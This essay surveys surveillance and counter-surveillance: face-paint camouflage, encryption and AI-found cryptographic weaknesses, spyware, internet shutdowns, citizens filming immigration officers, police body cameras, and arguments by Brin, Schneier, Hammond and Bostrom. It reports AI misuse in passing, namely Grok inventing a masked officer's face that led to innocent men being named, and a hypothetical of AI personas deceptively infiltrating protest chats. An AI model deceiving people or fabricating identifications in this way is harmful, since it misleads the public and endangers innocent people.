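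Hiding from face recognition is still hard. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, searched by computer for stripes and chevrons that would confuse recognition models and were simple enough to paint on a face. They then took 1,120 photos of 20 volunteers with and without painted patterns. Ten models recognised the unpainted faces 99.5 per cent of the time on average. A random pattern lowered this to 95 per cent and the best one to 80 per cent. The same pattern had lowered recognition to 26 per cent in computer-generated images, so most of the effect disappeared on real skin.

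Recognition rates also varied widely around the average. Two older models recognised only about half of the faces painted with the best pattern, while all three models built on transformers, a newer design, stayed above 90 per cent. The photos were sharp and well lit, which made faces harder to hide than they would be from a typical street camera. Several volunteers couldn't unlock their own phones while painted, which suggests that the paint works better against systems that require a very close match.

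Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity than the paint, which they see as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. People also cannot stay disguised all the time. Evtimov and colleagues built their scheme around posted photos because nobody can control when strangers and cameras take pictures.

People who disguise themselves also lose the advantage of moving second if the police keep the recording. A pattern that defeats the camera in March has to defeat any model the police run on that footage a year later, when the wearer, like someone who posted an altered photo, can no longer change it. Disguise therefore protects best against live recognition, and limits on how long the police may store video would make its protection last longer.

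### Encryption

Encryption has the same weakness in principle, because anyone who records the tenant's message in transit can keep trying to break it for decades. But breaking encryption takes more work.

A modern cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, such as a string of 128 binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ such keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Each extra digit doubles this work but adds almost none for the phone encrypting the message. If everybody's computers became a thousand times faster, ten more digits would make the search take about as long as before. Few contests between a citizen and a state favour the citizen so heavily, and a larger budget for computers makes almost no difference here.

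With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys. The company that runs the app can't read the messages it passes on, so it can't hand over readable messages in response to a court order. Two phones that have never communicated must first agree on a key over a network where others may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve without a secret.

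AI threatens shared-key ciphers and public-key methods to different degrees, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. Shared-key ciphers are deliberately messy, which leaves little structure for a mathematician to exploit. Public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure because it lets the key's owner decrypt messages. Cryptographers have found only a handful of mathematical problems with a suitable structure, and too few people have studied them to rule out an undiscovered, effective attack.

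Results from Anthropic in July 2026 fit this view. Its model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a form of AES, the most widely used cipher, weakened from the usual 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The improved attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out. The model's other main result did much more damage to its target, a public-key method called HAWK.

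### The HAWK case

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website comes from its supposed source. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, advanced HAWK to a third round of review as one of nine candidates for a future standard (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

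HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. It starts from a very orderly lattice and publishes a disguised version, as if the lattice had been turned to an odd angle. The secret key is essentially knowing how to turn it back. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry, a way of moving the lattice exactly onto itself, would make an attack possible. Nobody had shown whether an attacker could find one in HAWK.

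Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that this symmetry turns the search for the key into a search for the shortest step between points in lattices with about half as many dimensions. Because the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, halving them reduces the work to roughly its square root, which cuts the key's effective strength in half. For the smallest version of HAWK, which the designers had published as a challenge, the expected number of operations fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

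The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The one researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped the model's agents organise their work. Two of the agents looked into the decisive idea. One dropped it as unworkable, but the other worked out how to use it and convinced the first.

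Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published its findings on 28 July. HAWK stopped being a candidate on 29 July, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and larger keys would make it uncompetitive.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the method's designers, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had been working on an attack with a colleague, thinks only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The model therefore seems to have been days ahead of people on this problem, though it reached its result without a specialist in charge.

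HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but fortunately nobody was using it yet, so its designers could withdraw it before anyone's security depended on it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* calls the timing fortunate for cryptography as a whole, because the world is already replacing its public-key methods.

Even after adoption, a broken signature scheme would have done less lasting harm than broken encryption. Attackers could forge signatures until people switched schemes, but they couldn't use the flaw to read old messages. When encryption breaks, every recording of past messages becomes readable, and switching protects only new ones. Officials already worry about data that others collect today and decrypt ten years from now (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

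Martin's article is about four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November. One describes a new way for a future quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards, but the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice methods.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The New York Times then reported that AI models had found a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography, which web browsers, banking apps and messaging apps all use (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*). Anthropic had reportedly known about the vulnerability since October, and OpenAI reproduced the result in November.

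How much this exposes depends on details that are not yet public. Signal and Apple's iMessage already combine elliptic curves with a lattice method when two phones agree on a key, so an attacker would have to break both. If messages relied on elliptic curves alone, an agency that has stored them can wait for a way to decrypt them. The huge number of possible keys protects people from a government with faster computers, but not from one with a new method of attack, and AI is making such methods easier to find.

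### What encryption leaves open

Even perfect encryption hides only the content of messages. A messaging app's servers need an address to deliver each message, and the phone company can see when a device connects and roughly where it is. If one phone sends something to forty neighbours every Sunday night, and those neighbours' phones are all outside the town hall on Monday, the police can tell who is organising without reading the messages. Apps differ in how much of this information they keep. Signal has answered court orders with little more than the date someone opened an account and the date of its last connection, because it stores almost nothing else.

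Whoever controls a phone can read its encrypted messages, because the phone has to show its owner the readable text. A law that made apps scan messages on the phone before encrypting them would also rely on the text being readable there. Several companies sell governments spyware that takes over a phone, sometimes without its owner tapping on anything. In January 2025, WhatsApp said that spyware from the Israeli company Paragon had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. That May, a US jury ordered another Israeli company, NSO Group, to pay WhatsApp about $168 million over an earlier hacking campaign. A judge later reduced the sum to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

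Once Apple or Google learns of a flaw that spyware exploits, one update closes it on every phone that installs the update, and the spyware company has to find another. Both phone makers also try to prevent attacks. Apple's Lockdown Mode switches off features that spyware has used to get in, such as most kinds of message attachment, and the iPhones Apple launched in September 2025 have hardware checks against a common class of memory errors. Google added a setting similar to Lockdown Mode to Android in 2025. These measures make each attack more expensive, which pushes governments to save spyware for people they particularly want to watch. But no update can retrieve what spyware has already copied, and an old phone that no longer gets updates has none of this protection.

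AI could make flaws in phone software much easier to find, for phone makers as well as spyware companies. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit weaknesses in almost every piece of software it tried, including widely used encryption libraries. The weaknesses in those libraries came from programmers' mistakes rather than the mathematics of encryption, and similar mistakes can occur anywhere in a phone's code.

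Encryption also can't protect a group from its own members, since every member receives a readable copy. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) opens with an imagined scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas in American cities. They post like ordinary residents for months, win enough trust to get into the Signal and Telegram groups where people organise protests, and pass on names, times and careless remarks. Ball calls this "a near-future hypothetical" but argues that the technology already exists and that only policy and budgets prevent its use in this way.

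Human informers have always been able to join private groups and report on them, but each one needs a salary and can attend only so many meetings. If software personas can do the same, large groups become very hard to keep private. Suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance of being an informer. A group of ten then has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, but that chance falls to 37 per cent for a group of 100 and 5 per cent for a group of 300. Members can keep the personas out by admitting only people they have met in person, which also keeps the group small.

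### When the state cuts the connection

All of these protections depend on messages getting through. On 8 January 2026, as protests spread across Iran, the government cut off almost the whole country's internet. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at around 1 per cent of its usual level. A government that controls the cables can do this at any time, and citizens can't undo it with better software.

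Some Iranians had prepared for it by smuggling in terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, although using one was a crime under Iranian law. People used them to keep sending videos of the protests and the crackdown out of the country, but many users reported heavy interference, which was worse in some areas than others.

A satellite's signal is very faint by the time it reaches the ground, so a transmitter a few streets away can jam it. This contest is closer to an arms race than the one over photos, because SpaceX can change how its terminals work through a software update and the government can then change its jammers, so neither keeps the advantage for long. The terminal's owner is more vulnerable than SpaceX. Her dish needs a clear view of the sky, so officers can look for it on roofs and balconies, and they can try to trace the radio signals it gives off.

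Satellite terminals are also more useful for getting news out of a country than for organising inside it. A few households with a dish can show the world what is happening, but they can't use it to reach neighbours who have no connection. In Dragu and Lupu's framework, the shutdown makes organising harder for nearly everyone at once.

Shutting down the network also hurts the government. Shops and banks need the same network as protesters, and the police lose the messages, posts and location records they would otherwise have collected. These losses make a shutdown a poor long-term policy, though it is sensible for a government that fears it may fall within days.

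### What hiding costs

The first drawback of hiding is the effort it takes. The face paint alone takes five to ten minutes to put on. A person who hides also has to be careful every time, because the police need only one mistake. A single unaltered photo posted by a cousin can undo years of posting altered ones.

Hiding can also attract attention. Anyone can notice a face covered in chevrons, and software can detect photos altered by Fawkes or LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a simple model that caught 99.8 per cent of the altered photos, and 99.8 per cent of the photos it flagged really were altered. They point out that the police could use such a detector to pick out people who are trying to avoid recognition.

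How suspicious a protection looks depends on who else uses it. Suppose a district has 20 organisers, and all of them use the same encrypted app. If only 100 residents have the app, one user in five is an organiser, and the police have a short list to work through. If 8,000 residents have it, only one user in 400 is, so having the app is very weak evidence that someone is an organiser. This is a strong reason to prefer encryption that is on by default in popular apps over special tools for worried people, because the many people who use popular apps for everyday messages give organisers cover.

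People who hide from surveillance have to give up some of their public life, and no tool can prevent that. The threshold in the VK study suggests that people join in when they can see others joining. A campaign that admits only trusted friends and meets with phones switched off is hard to watch, but most people in the building will never hear of it. The tenant can keep her drafts, legal advice and donor list private, but her leaflet has to reach strangers, her meeting has to be open to anyone, and her petition needs real names if the council is to take notice.

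## What citizens gain by watching officials

The tenant can't hide a public campaign, but she can film the police who come to watch it. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues that people can live with pervasive surveillance as long as they can also watch those who watch them.

### Two cities

*The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of Brin's book, describes two cities of the near future. Both have cameras on every lamp post and hardly any street crime. In one city, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any resident can look through any street camera and the cameras inside police headquarters. An officer arresting a shoplifter there takes care to follow the rules, because strangers may be watching. Brin believes cameras will spread regardless of the law, so people can choose only between these two cities.

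The engineer Steve Mann calls watching from below "sousveillance", from the French for "under" and "watch". *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) describes what happened when Mann and his students wore cameras into Canadian shops and malls. Ordinary people often accepted being filmed by other ordinary people. Staff objected, most of all in shops that had many cameras of their own, but they were more tolerant if the wearer seemed to be filming on an employer's orders. When Mann and his students asked about a shop's own cameras, clerks referred them to managers, managers to head office, and head office to insurance companies.

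Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that giving two people equal information about each other doesn't remove a difference in power between them. If a police officer demands someone's identity card, he can search databases for her name, open a file on her or put her on a watch list. She gains no comparable power by reading his card. Schneier suggests that the more power people already have, the more they gain from new information.

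Some invented numbers show what this means. Suppose the state's power is the square of its information, while the citizens' power simply equals theirs:

| Who watches | State's information | Citizens' information | State's power | Citizens' power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the state | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Only citizens | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

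Schneier objects that if hardly anyone watches at the start and both sides then get ten times the information, the state ends up ten times as powerful as its citizens. Brin argues that if the state is already watching, letting citizens watch too cuts the state's lead from 100:1 to 10:1. They disagree largely about the starting point.

Schneier would prefer the last row, in which government is open and citizens have privacy. Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replies that elites would write the rules about who counts as an elite, and asks when in history they have ever let themselves be blinded. He also thinks citizens can raise their exponent by pooling their influence in campaign groups, or by setting one elite against another. He adds that when police arrest people for recording them, judges throw the arrests out "every time". That is too strong as a general claim, and it relies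 on judges to act on the evidence the camera provides.

### Immigration officers and the people filming them

US immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026 offers a fairly good test, because officers and the public both got new ways to identify each other. ICE officers, who could already use purchased location data, received a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs for a name and immigration record. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had made over 100,000 scans in the field.

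Citizens had several tools of their own. Joshua Aaron's iPhone app ICEBlock let people report agents to other users within five miles, and reports disappeared after four hours. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group for sharing sightings around Chicago. Mark Hodges's app Eyes Up collected videos of ICE operations, but his moderators reviewed each one before publishing it, so the app was little use for following agents in real time.

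Many agents wore masks. In August 2025 Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, told Politico that his volunteers had used AI to help identify at least 20 masked officers. The software generates the covered part of a face, and a face-search website then looks for similar photos. The method's weakness is that the software has to invent whatever the mask hides.

After an ICE officer shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, people asked the chatbot Grok to unmask him. It produced a made-up face, and social media users attached the name Steve Grove to the officer. Two men with that name, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, had no connection with the shooting. Journalists identified the real officer from court records after officials mentioned that a car had dragged him several months earlier.

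Both sides were using face recognition, but they could do different things with a match, much as Schneier would predict. An officer who gets a match can detain the person on the spot, while an activist can publish the name and hope someone acts on it.

### How the government answered

Apple approved ICEBlock in April 2025, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Jamie Raskin to the Justice Department (Raskin, 2026). It became one of the most popular apps in the App Store after CNN reported on it that summer. In a separate letter to Apple, Raskin wrote that Aaron, the app's developer, received death threats and that the Justice Department fired his wife, who worked there as a forensic accountant.

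EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes Attorney General Pam Bondi's announcement on 2 October: "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple complied the same day. Google soon removed similar apps, and Apple also took down Eyes Up, although it was not a live tracker, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Facebook disabled Rosado's group in mid-October, two days after the activist Laura Loomer complained about it to Bondi. Facebook's moderators had previously removed only five of the group's many thousands of posts and comments, according to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026).

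The government said it was protecting its officers. In September 2025 a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) told Apple that he had used ICEBlock beforehand to track agents. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Apple cited safety information from law enforcement when it removed the app, and gave the shooting as a reason again a year later. Aaron answered that nobody needs an app to find an ICE building.

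Officials also said that assaults on ICE officers had risen by more than 1,000 per cent. Colorado Public Radio searched court records and found that charges for assaulting federal officers had risen by about a quarter. Charges don't capture every assault, but the gap is very large. Even the smaller increase is a reason to worry about apps that show officers' current locations, though a much weaker reason to remove an archive of old videos.

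The government also targeted individuals. The Department of Homeland Security sent technology companies subpoenas, which needed no judge's approval, for the names behind accounts that tracked or criticised ICE. It withdrew one about a Pennsylvania group after the American Civil Liberties Union challenged it in court, but the New York Times reported in February 2026 that companies had complied with some of the others. In Los Angeles, a federal grand jury indicted three women on charges of following an ICE officer home and publishing the address. Following an officer home is very different from filming an arrest in the street, and a law can distinguish between them.

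Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed making it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation, but other senators proposed to require immigration officers to show identification and bar them from wearing most masks. California passed a mask ban, but in February 2026 a federal judge blocked it for federal agents because it exempted the state's own police.

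Rosado and Hodges sued with help from FIRE, a free-speech organisation. In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by making "thinly veiled threats" to prosecute Apple and Facebook, according to the Miami Herald's *Judge issues injunction to keep DHS from attempting to block web page*. In May he ordered the officials to stop pressuring the companies. On 12 November the government agreed to make that order permanent, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*.

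The injunction was a clear legal win, but it came thirteen months after the removals and never required Apple or Facebook to restore anything. Rosado had started a second group in the meantime, but the original had disappeared during the Chicago arrest campaign it was meant to document. In Dragu and Lupu's terms, the government had made organising harder when it mattered most.

In a separate case, *Aaron v. Bondi*, Aaron says that officials' threats of prosecution made him abandon an Android version of ICEBlock (Vamshidhar and Martire, 2026). The government answered that he had no standing to sue the attorney general over Apple's decision. The case was still open in July 2026.

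### From a recording to a consequence

For a recording to get an official punished, someone has to capture the event, show that the recording is genuine, bring it to people's attention and find an institution willing to act. Schneier describes a case where all of this happened. Police in New York arrested 17-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in 2005, and he secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After Crespo's lawyers produced the recording in court, prosecutors offered Crespo a sentence of seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was charged with perjury.

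Nearly everyone carries a camera, so recording officials is now easy. AI helps most afterwards, by transcribing hundreds of hours of footage, finding the few minutes that matter and lining up videos taken from different angles. Only large organisations used to have the staff for this work, so AI lets groups with little money, such as a tenants' association, do what they previously could not.

Several independent videos are much harder to dismiss than one. On 24 January 2026 federal agents in Minneapolis killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. Officials described both Pretti and Good as domestic terrorists. In a letter to Google, Raskin credits witnesses and phone footage with exposing these descriptions as false. He is a political opponent of the administration, but news organisations that compared the Pretti videos frame by frame reached a similar conclusion. The videos showed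 Pretti holding a phone, and an agent apparently taking away his gun before the first shot.

AI also gave people who wanted to dismiss the real footage a fake to point to. Somebody used it to sharpen a blurred still from one of the Pretti videos, and the software produced an officer without a head. Senator Dick Durbin displayed this picture in the Senate, and his office later apologised. The White House had just published an altered photograph of an arrested protester, Nekima Levy Armstrong, that made her appear to be crying.

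The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for what dishonest people gain when the public knows that fakes exist. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested for this effect in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians who called a written report misinformation kept more support than those who didn't. The same claim made little difference when people had seen a video. This is encouraging for people who film the police, but the experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, when convincing fake video was rare.

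Cameras can now attach a cryptographic signature to a file, which lets others check whether anyone has altered it since. This would help most with a single video that no other witness can confirm. But the signature may also help the police identify the camera's owner, so a good system has to verify the file without revealing who owns the camera.

Even when nobody disputes the footage, somebody has to act on it. Mann and colleagues note that the Los Angeles police officers filmed beating Rodney King in 1991 stood trial but escaped conviction. That is true of the state trial in 1992, but a year later a federal jury saw the same footage and convicted two of them. In Minneapolis, by contrast, the possible offenders were federal agents. The day after Good's death, Minnesota's investigators said that federal officials had cut off their access to the evidence. After Pretti's death, the administration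 pulled the Border Patrol commander Gregory Bovino out of the city, and the Justice Department opened a civil rights investigation. Video had clearly changed the politics, but the government whose agents had fired still controlled much of what a prosecutor would need.

### What cameras have changed

Police body cameras provide the best measurements, because departments can assign them at random. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens' Complaints Against the Police* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015) compared shifts with and without cameras for a year in Rialto, California. Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without.

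In a much larger trial in Washington, DC, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) followed 2,224 officers and detected no effect of body-worn cameras on the use of force or on complaints (*A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*). This result deserves more weight than Rialto's, which is based on 25 incidents in a small department.

One explanation for the difference is that some officers controlled when their cameras recorded. Ariel and other researchers combined ten trials and found that police use of force fell by 37 per cent where officers kept their cameras on as instructed, but rose by 71 per cent where officers chose when to record. The trials did not randomly assign officers to follow the instructions, so those who did may have been calmer to begin with.

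Cameras had a clearer effect on complaints in Chicago, where a civilian agency outside the police department investigates many of them. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Cubukcu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) found that after officers began wearing cameras, investigators closed fewer cases for lack of evidence and upheld more complaints.

Federal agents in the same city show what happens when the outside authority cannot make its decisions stick. In October 2025 Judge Sara Ellis ordered immigration agents who had body cameras to turn them on during operations. The footage contradicted much of what they had reported. Bovino had said that a rock hit him before he threw tear gas, and Ellis found that he had lied. One video showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report from a short description and a few pictures. According to Bloomberg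 Government's *Federal Violence in Chicago Shocks Conscience, Judge Says* (2025), Ellis called the government's claims of widespread violence against agents not credible. She limited the use of tear gas and required visible identification.

An appeals court soon suspended her order, then threw it out in March 2026 by two votes to one, calling it "overbroad, constitutionally suspect" (Sinkewicz, *Appeals court lifts injunction on Trump’s Chicago immigration operation*, 2026). In another Chicago case, a judge extended a court settlement after finding that ICE had broken it by arresting 22 of 26 people without warrants (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Blasts ICE Noncompliance With Chicago Court Settlement*, 2025).

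Brin is therefore right that watching officials can reduce their power, but only where somebody independent of them can punish the misconduct that people record. If an officer shoves the tenant at her own meeting and a neighbour films it, the video gives her a good chance before an independent review board that can discipline him, but it may do little for her if his own department decides the case.

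## How dangerous tools in private hands lead to more surveillance

Governments want surveillance for their own purposes, but voters often ask for it too, because they fear what other private people might do. A model that helps a tenant through several hundred pages of planning rules could also help someone plan an attack they could not have managed alone. A few bad people may be enough to do great harm, even though Hotz is surely right that good people outnumber them. Nobody knows in advance who the bad ones are, so measures against them usually affect everybody. Wider access to AI can therefore lead to more surveillance, even under a government that did not set out to watch people.

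### X-ray glasses

In his 2023 essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond described how dangerous tools in private hands lead to more surveillance. He imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes, even in old photos. A wearer might notice a lump in a friend's thyroid and catch a cancer early, but nobody could count on privacy in a bedroom or changing room again.

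Hammond expects society to respond to x-ray glasses in some mixture of three ways. People could change their norms and stop minding if others see them naked. They could adapt by wearing lead underwear and building thicker walls. Or the government could restrict the glasses and send out inspectors, who would presumably need x-ray glasses themselves, to catch people wearing them. This would take what he calls an "x-ray Leviathan". Because each person gains by wearing a pair whatever the others do, he does not think people could agree not to use them. Nearly everyone ends up with the glasses, including people who would have preferred a world without them.

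The glasses stand for AI, and Hammond thinks the comparison is almost literal, since researchers have already used Wi-Fi signals to work out how people in a room are standing. He does not want to stop AI, and suggests that faster progress on defensive uses may be the best way to make adaptation easier than enforcement. But he warns that people like Hotz could bring about the surveillance state they fear most if they publish powerful models before defences are ready.

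### Why a few people set the rule for everyone

Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, but he doubts that this will keep the response small. His reason is what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the minority rule, in which a small group that won't or can't compromise sets the terms for everyone. For example, fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts.

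With both peanut bans and airport security, it is easier to impose one rule on everybody than to work out whom it needs to cover. The comparison is inexact, though, because a peanut ban protects a minority, while airport security protects the majority from one. Going without peanuts for an afternoon is also a very small burden, much smaller than being searched by officials.

Hammond's main example is the United States after September 2001. Before then, airport security was almost invisible, and people could drive between Canada and the US without a passport. Then 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, letters containing anthrax killed five more, and Richard Reid tried to light a bomb in his shoe during a flight. In response to these attacks by about twenty people, Congress passed the Patriot Act, the government paid for new surveillance technology, and airports began searching hundreds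 of millions of travellers far more thoroughly.

Hammond thinks the country over-reacted, and mentions an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The figure appears to come from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who published an estimate of 1,595 in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2006. Gigerenzer found that for about twelve months after the attacks, Americans drove more on interstate highways and fatal crashes stayed above their usual level. He couldn't tell which drivers would otherwise have flown, so fear of flying is a plausible cause but not a certain one. The estimate also doesn't measure any harm from surveillance.

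Hammond also complains that the security measures outlasted the fear, and that officials have used some of them against domestic threats. American airports did not let most passengers keep their shoes on again until July 2025, more than 23 years after Reid's attempt. But emergency powers don't always last. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

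AI could make airport security nearly invisible again. Hammond imagines a camera that checks each traveller's face against a database as they walk in, and also analyses their expression, body language and social media posts. Travellers would spend less time queueing but reveal more about themselves. An airport can do this because it controls its own building, whereas a shop or a public park mostly relies on the goodwill of strangers. Hammond expects more of these places to operate like airports if AI lets people do serious harm anywhere.

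### One big watcher or many small ones

Hammond thinks liberal democracy could easily give way to either of two outcomes. One is an "AI Leviathan", a single worldwide authority that keeps order through total surveillance and a social credit system. In the other, governments fail to adapt and lose their functions to private organisations that use AI better.

In a later essay, also for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond follows the second path to about 2040, assuming the US government hardly changes. In his scenario, neighbourhoods link hundreds of doorbell cameras into private face-recognition networks, which alert residents when a known burglar walks by. Cities reincorporate as companies, scan every car at a checkpoint and test waste water for engineered germs. He presents this as informed speculation. He also thinks some countries could become open societies with capable digital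 governments, as Estonia has begun to do.

People in these private cities would still be watched, but by their landlord. Hammond points out that people already accept this from casinos and employers, and can leave if they dislike it. He lists as an advantage of private security that companies "aren't obligated to respect your rights in the same way as governments". That helps someone who wants burglars kept out and can afford to choose among cities. The tenant would lose the constitutional rights that protect her leaflet from the police, and being free to leave wouldn't help her, because she is fighting to stay in her building.

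### The easy bomb

Building a nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which people could make nuclear weapons from simple materials such as glass and batteries. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept this secret for long, because he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed physics departments, the physicists would have tried to guess the reason. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments would have seized glass and batteries, raided homes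 and paid informers. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario; in the pessimistic one, law and order collapse.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

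The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

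Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, so a government has to stop them before they act. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that if the tags cost $140 per person a year, supplying the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output. Encryption would give no protection, since the cameras would see what people type and read.

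### For and against watching everyone

Bostrom gives several reasons for building such a surveillance system. It could nearly eliminate many crimes, which might let courts punish the remaining ones less harshly and let strangers trust each other more. Because the system would take years to build and a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction at any time, one option is to build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. He adds that a system built carefully in a calm period might be less dangerous than one that a frightened government builds in a crisis.

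Bostrom also notes that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide. Others might become bland and guarded because everything they said was on record. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that a surveillance system built for good purposes would be hard to dismantle if it fell into the wrong hands. One safeguard might be to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the recordings. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits of the system would outweigh its dangers.

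In Dragu and Lupu's model, opponents can win only if the government fails to stop them from organising. Suppose a system could stop 99.9 per cent of people preparing an attack, and officials then used it equally well against people preparing a protest. Even an opposition that was certain to win once organised would have only one chance in a thousand of winning. Bostrom wants to suppress only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, but the tags would also record everything else.

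In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responds to an earlier version of Bostrom's argument. He doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Other critics think that a government could use such a system to make its power permanent, especially while many democracies are weakening. Some of them consider a permanent tyranny worse than the disaster the system is meant to prevent.

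Surveillance of individuals also does little to restrain governments, which have killed far more people than lone attackers have. Bostrom acknowledges that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely a black ball is compared with how likely officials are to abuse the system. Bostrom says his argument for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, so someone who puts the probability at 10 per cent should give the argument ten times as much weight as someone who puts it at 1 per cent.

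### Three remedies in numbers

Suppose that 10 million people hold a dangerous tool and one in a million of them would misuse it. Each of these ten people has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. If N is the number of holders, q the share who would misuse the tool, s their chance of success and m the share of them whom monitoring stops, then

expected disasters a year = N × q × s × (1 − m)

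With no monitoring, that makes one a year. A government could restrict access to the tool, pay for better defences or monitor everyone who has it:

| Change | Expected disasters a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% |
| Access shrinks from 10 million people to 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| Defences halve each attacker's chance of success | 0.5 | 39% |
| Monitoring stops 90 per cent of attackers | 0.1 | 10% |
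| All three | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Restricting access takes the tool away from 9 million people, nearly all of them harmless, but nobody has to watch what they do afterwards. It may work less well than the table suggests, because determined attackers will try harder than others to keep the tool. If five of the ten attackers still have it, the expected number is 0.5.

Monitoring lets everybody keep the tool, but 10 million people lose some privacy so that the police can stop nine of them. False alarms would also put some innocent people under suspicion. Better defences, such as vaccines or repaired software, cost money but take away hardly any freedom. However, they would have to cut attackers' chances of success by 90% to match the tenfold reduction from the other two remedies.

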